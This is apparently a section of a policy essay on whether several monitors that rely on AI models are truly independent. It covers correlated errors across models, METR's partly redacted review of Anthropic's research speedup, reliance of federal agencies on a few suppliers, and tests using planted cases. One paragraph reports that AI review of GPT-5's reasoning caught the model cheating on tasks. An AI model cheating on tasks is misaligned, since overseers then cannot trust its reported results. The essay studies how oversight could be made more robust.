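A vote among models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but nobody could have identified a correct model without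 already knowing the answer. A monitor is in a better position if it can investigate every model's warnings, but it would also have to investigate all the false alarms.

A model's consistency when asked the same question repeatedly is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to repeat their shared wrong answers when asked again. The comparison covered only 46 difficult science questions, too few to establish how often the two companies' models make the same errors.

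Part of the similarity among models may come from the tests used to measure it. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from general skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mainly from one small model. Inspectors' files have no answer letters, so multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how alike models would be at an inspectorate.

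### What shared mistakes do to two payroll agencies

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Suppose two payroll agencies each miss a share m of the cheating companies, and their misses have a correlation r. The chance that both miss the same company is:

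m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two monitors each have a miss rate of 40 percent and their misses have a correlation of 0.77, the probability that both miss is 0.16 + 0.77 × 0.24, or 34.5 percent. The table shows the probability for other correlations.

| Correlation between misses | Both agencies miss | At least one catches | Gain from the second agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16.0% | 84.0% | 24.0 points |
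| 0.2 (like human forecasters) | 20.8% | 79.2% | 19.2 points |
| 0.77 (like the three AI models) | 34.5% | 65.5% | 5.5 points |
| 1 (same misses) | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0 points |

The second agency loses more than three-quarters of its value at 0.77. That is worse than in the beta-factor model with half of all misses shared, where two agencies both missed 24 percent.

The 0.77 figure is probably too high for payroll inspections. When an event surprises everyone, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they used different information, whereas a good inspector can find a hidden wage fraud. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.65 when they compared models' ratings of job applicants with a human's, and screening applicants is closer to an inspector's work. But that figure has a similar flaw, because any mistake by the human counts as an error by every model.

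Shared errors also make averages less reliable, though averaging seemed the best way to notice a slow loss of human influence. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough estimates of unknown quantities by about 15 small models. The models' errors correlated at 0.59, so 30 estimates were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. In general, n estimates whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent estimates.

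By that formula, 16 agencies are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. If all 16 used AI to judge who had made each decision, and the errors in their measured changes correlated at 0.59, their average would detect the one-point annual decline 16 percent of the time. The rate would be 13 percent for a single agency and 64 percent for 16 agencies with independent errors.

The loss might be smaller in practice, because a constant undercount barely distorts a trend. But if the agencies all switched to a new model in the same month, all 16 series could jump together, and analysts could easily mistake that for a real change in society.

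### Evidence that only the laboratory holds

Using different models does little to make monitors independent if their evidence comes from one company. For example, most of the evidence on how much AI now speeds up AI research concerns AI companies' unreleased models and internal projects. This speedup matters for human influence because people may have less time and less say over each new model if AI does more of the work.

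In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a risk report stating that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

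In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR, as a second monitor, thus found that Anthropic's account understated the pace, which nobody could have shown from the public version of the report alone.

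METR published its own estimate the same day, 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

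Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the company's data on recent internal models rule that out. The estimate still ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

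Readers cannot settle such questions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That may be a good reason, since publishing research secrets could speed up the process METR was measuring. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

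METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depended on the company in other ways. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes what METR disclosed. Anthropic gave METR free use of AI, which METR used mostly to analyze data, so it was probably examining Anthropic's records with Anthropic's own models. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

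The FDIC had a different problem at Washington Mutual. It had a rival regulator's conclusions but could not see the loan files, while METR saw much of the underlying evidence but could not show it to anyone else. In both cases, the organization being monitored, or a monitor friendlier to it, set the limits of the review.

Reviewers who rely on a company for access can still criticize it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. Redactions on the scale of November's are also not inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. That report concerned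 the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, which may involve fewer trade secrets than the pace of research.

A British House of Commons committee has since asked for the full November report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. With that copy, the committee could check METR's reasoning, but it would still not know about any evidence that Anthropic had not given METR. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Since both worked from Anthropic's data, their agreement is weak evidence that the data are complete.

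### One supplier for many agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates OneGov agreements, central contracts that let US agencies buy AI services at a discount. FedScoop reported that millions of federal employees had used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude under these deals by August 2026. GSA then announced a 27-month, half-price agreement with OpenAI, expected to start in October. GSA also lists a 40 percent discount on Claude until January 2029.

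Every federal agency is allowed to use these agreements, but that doesn't show how many do. The clearest count is for USAi, GSA's shared platform for trying out AI models. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* quotes GSA budget documents that report 15 pilot agencies and a substantial waiting list.

The agreements do not force agencies to buy anything. A GSA official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026) said they mainly draw attention to certain options. That could be enough to make agencies more alike, since a busy inspectorate has little reason to look for an unusual product when GSA has already negotiated a discount on a familiar one. The Claude discount is also open to state and local governments. A state labor office has its own revenue, staff and governor, but it could still miss the same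 frauds as a federal one if both bought the same model.

In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them, citing national security, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions around the start of July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Customers could presumably use older models in the meantime, so an agency that had planned for the loss could have kept working.

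A separate dispute affected government users. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). In August a federal judge ruled that the administration's attempts to ban the company, including the designation, were unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). A week later a Pentagon official said the designation still stood (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026).

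Both withdrawals began with decisions by the executive branch. A president who can dismiss the heads of several monitors may also be able to take away the software they all use, and might not have to acknowledge interfering with their findings.

The loss of a supplier is easy to notice, so an ordinary standby can work, as it does for a power cut, if each agency has a contract with another supplier and has practiced switching. Protection against such a loss is probably the best reason to buy from several companies. Using different suppliers protects less against shared mistakes. In the payroll example, when the agencies' misses go from identical to correlated at 0.77, joint detection rises only from 60 percent to 65.5 percent.

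### Adding AI to inspectors or replacing them

AI could nevertheless make redundancy much more affordable, because it can read files that inspectors don't have time to open. The Bureau of Justice Statistics used its news-sorting software in a similar way to find deaths during arrests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described how AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 had detected many cases of the model cheating on tasks. Neither example compares AI with spending the same money on more staff, but both involved so much text that human review alone would have been very expensive.

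Shared AI can help or harm detection, depending largely on whether agencies keep their inspectors. Suppose each payroll agency's inspectors miss 40 percent of cheating companies, while an AI system misses 30 percent, independently of the inspectors. The agencies could replace their inspectors with the AI, or use both and investigate any company that either one flags.

| Arrangement | Each agency alone | Two agencies together |
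|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 60% | 84.0% |
| Same AI model replaces inspectors | 70% | 70.0% |
| Different models replace inspectors (correlation 0.77) | 70% | 74.8% |
| Same AI model plus inspectors | 88% | 95.2% |
| Different models plus inspectors (correlation 0.77) | 88% | 96.0% |

If AI replaces the inspectors, each agency catches more cheats on its own, but the two together catch fewer. An efficiency review of one agency at a time would show an improvement in both. If the inspectors stay and AI is added, the share of cheats who escape falls from 16 in 100 to about five, even if both agencies use the same model. Buying different models lowers that share by less than one additional percentage point.

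Even if it replaced the inspectors, an AI model shared by both agencies would catch more cheats than the two independent teams if it missed fewer than 16 percent of them. Models are improving quickly and may already be that good on some kinds of file. But the government would then have only one monitor, however good, and nobody else to discover what it misses.

The figures for using both AI and inspectors are also optimistic. Inspectors who trust the AI may check less carefully, as people did with reliable partners in the experiments on shirking, and both may miss well-forged pay slips. Using both also adds false alarms. A government could limit the loss of care by having inspectors examine a random sample of files before they see what the AI flagged.

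### Testing whether monitors are independent

Planted cases can also show whether agencies that use AI are independent monitors. Suppose two agencies each miss 120 of the same 300 fake payroll frauds. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 48 of the same frauds, and that number would rarely exceed 60 by chance. If the correlation between their misses is 0.77, both will miss about 103.

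*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measures how much two AI models' errors overlap when they classify documents. It divides the number of documents that both models got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. For the two payroll agencies, this ratio would be 0.25 if they were independent and about 0.75 at the higher correlation. The study also found that encoders, which analyze text but don't write it, made different mistakes from chatbot-style models. When one agency uses a chatbot, a second might therefore be more independent if it uses a specialized classifier instead of another company's chatbot.

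Two agencies may miss the same fraud because it is hard to find. Officials should therefore give the planted cases to a few inspectors who work without AI. If the inspectors catch frauds that both AI-assisted agencies miss, the software is the likely cause. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for difficulty in a similar way, by measuring how often other models give the same wrong answer and counting only agreement beyond that level.

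The planted cases have to be new, since a model may have learned published ones during training. When *The Oracle's Fingerprint* excluded questions that might have leaked, 414 of the 568 remained and the correlation barely changed. A leak could matter more if a supplier had trained its model on an agency's old test.

GSA could run a drill to test how much agencies depend on shared suppliers. It would switch off one model for a day and record which agencies' checks stop, how quickly they resume, and how many agencies turn to the same replacement.

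Planted cases are harder to use on company data, because METR cannot insert a fake slowdown into Anthropic's records. A government could instead require a developer to give the same raw data to two evaluators, who would work separately and submit their conclusions before comparing them. That would reveal mistakes in analysis. An evaluator could look for missing data by checking the company's figures against sources the company doesn't control, such as chip deliveries, electricity use or interviews with former employees.

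All of these tests need repeating when the software changes, because two agencies that passed in spring with different models may be using the same one by autumn.
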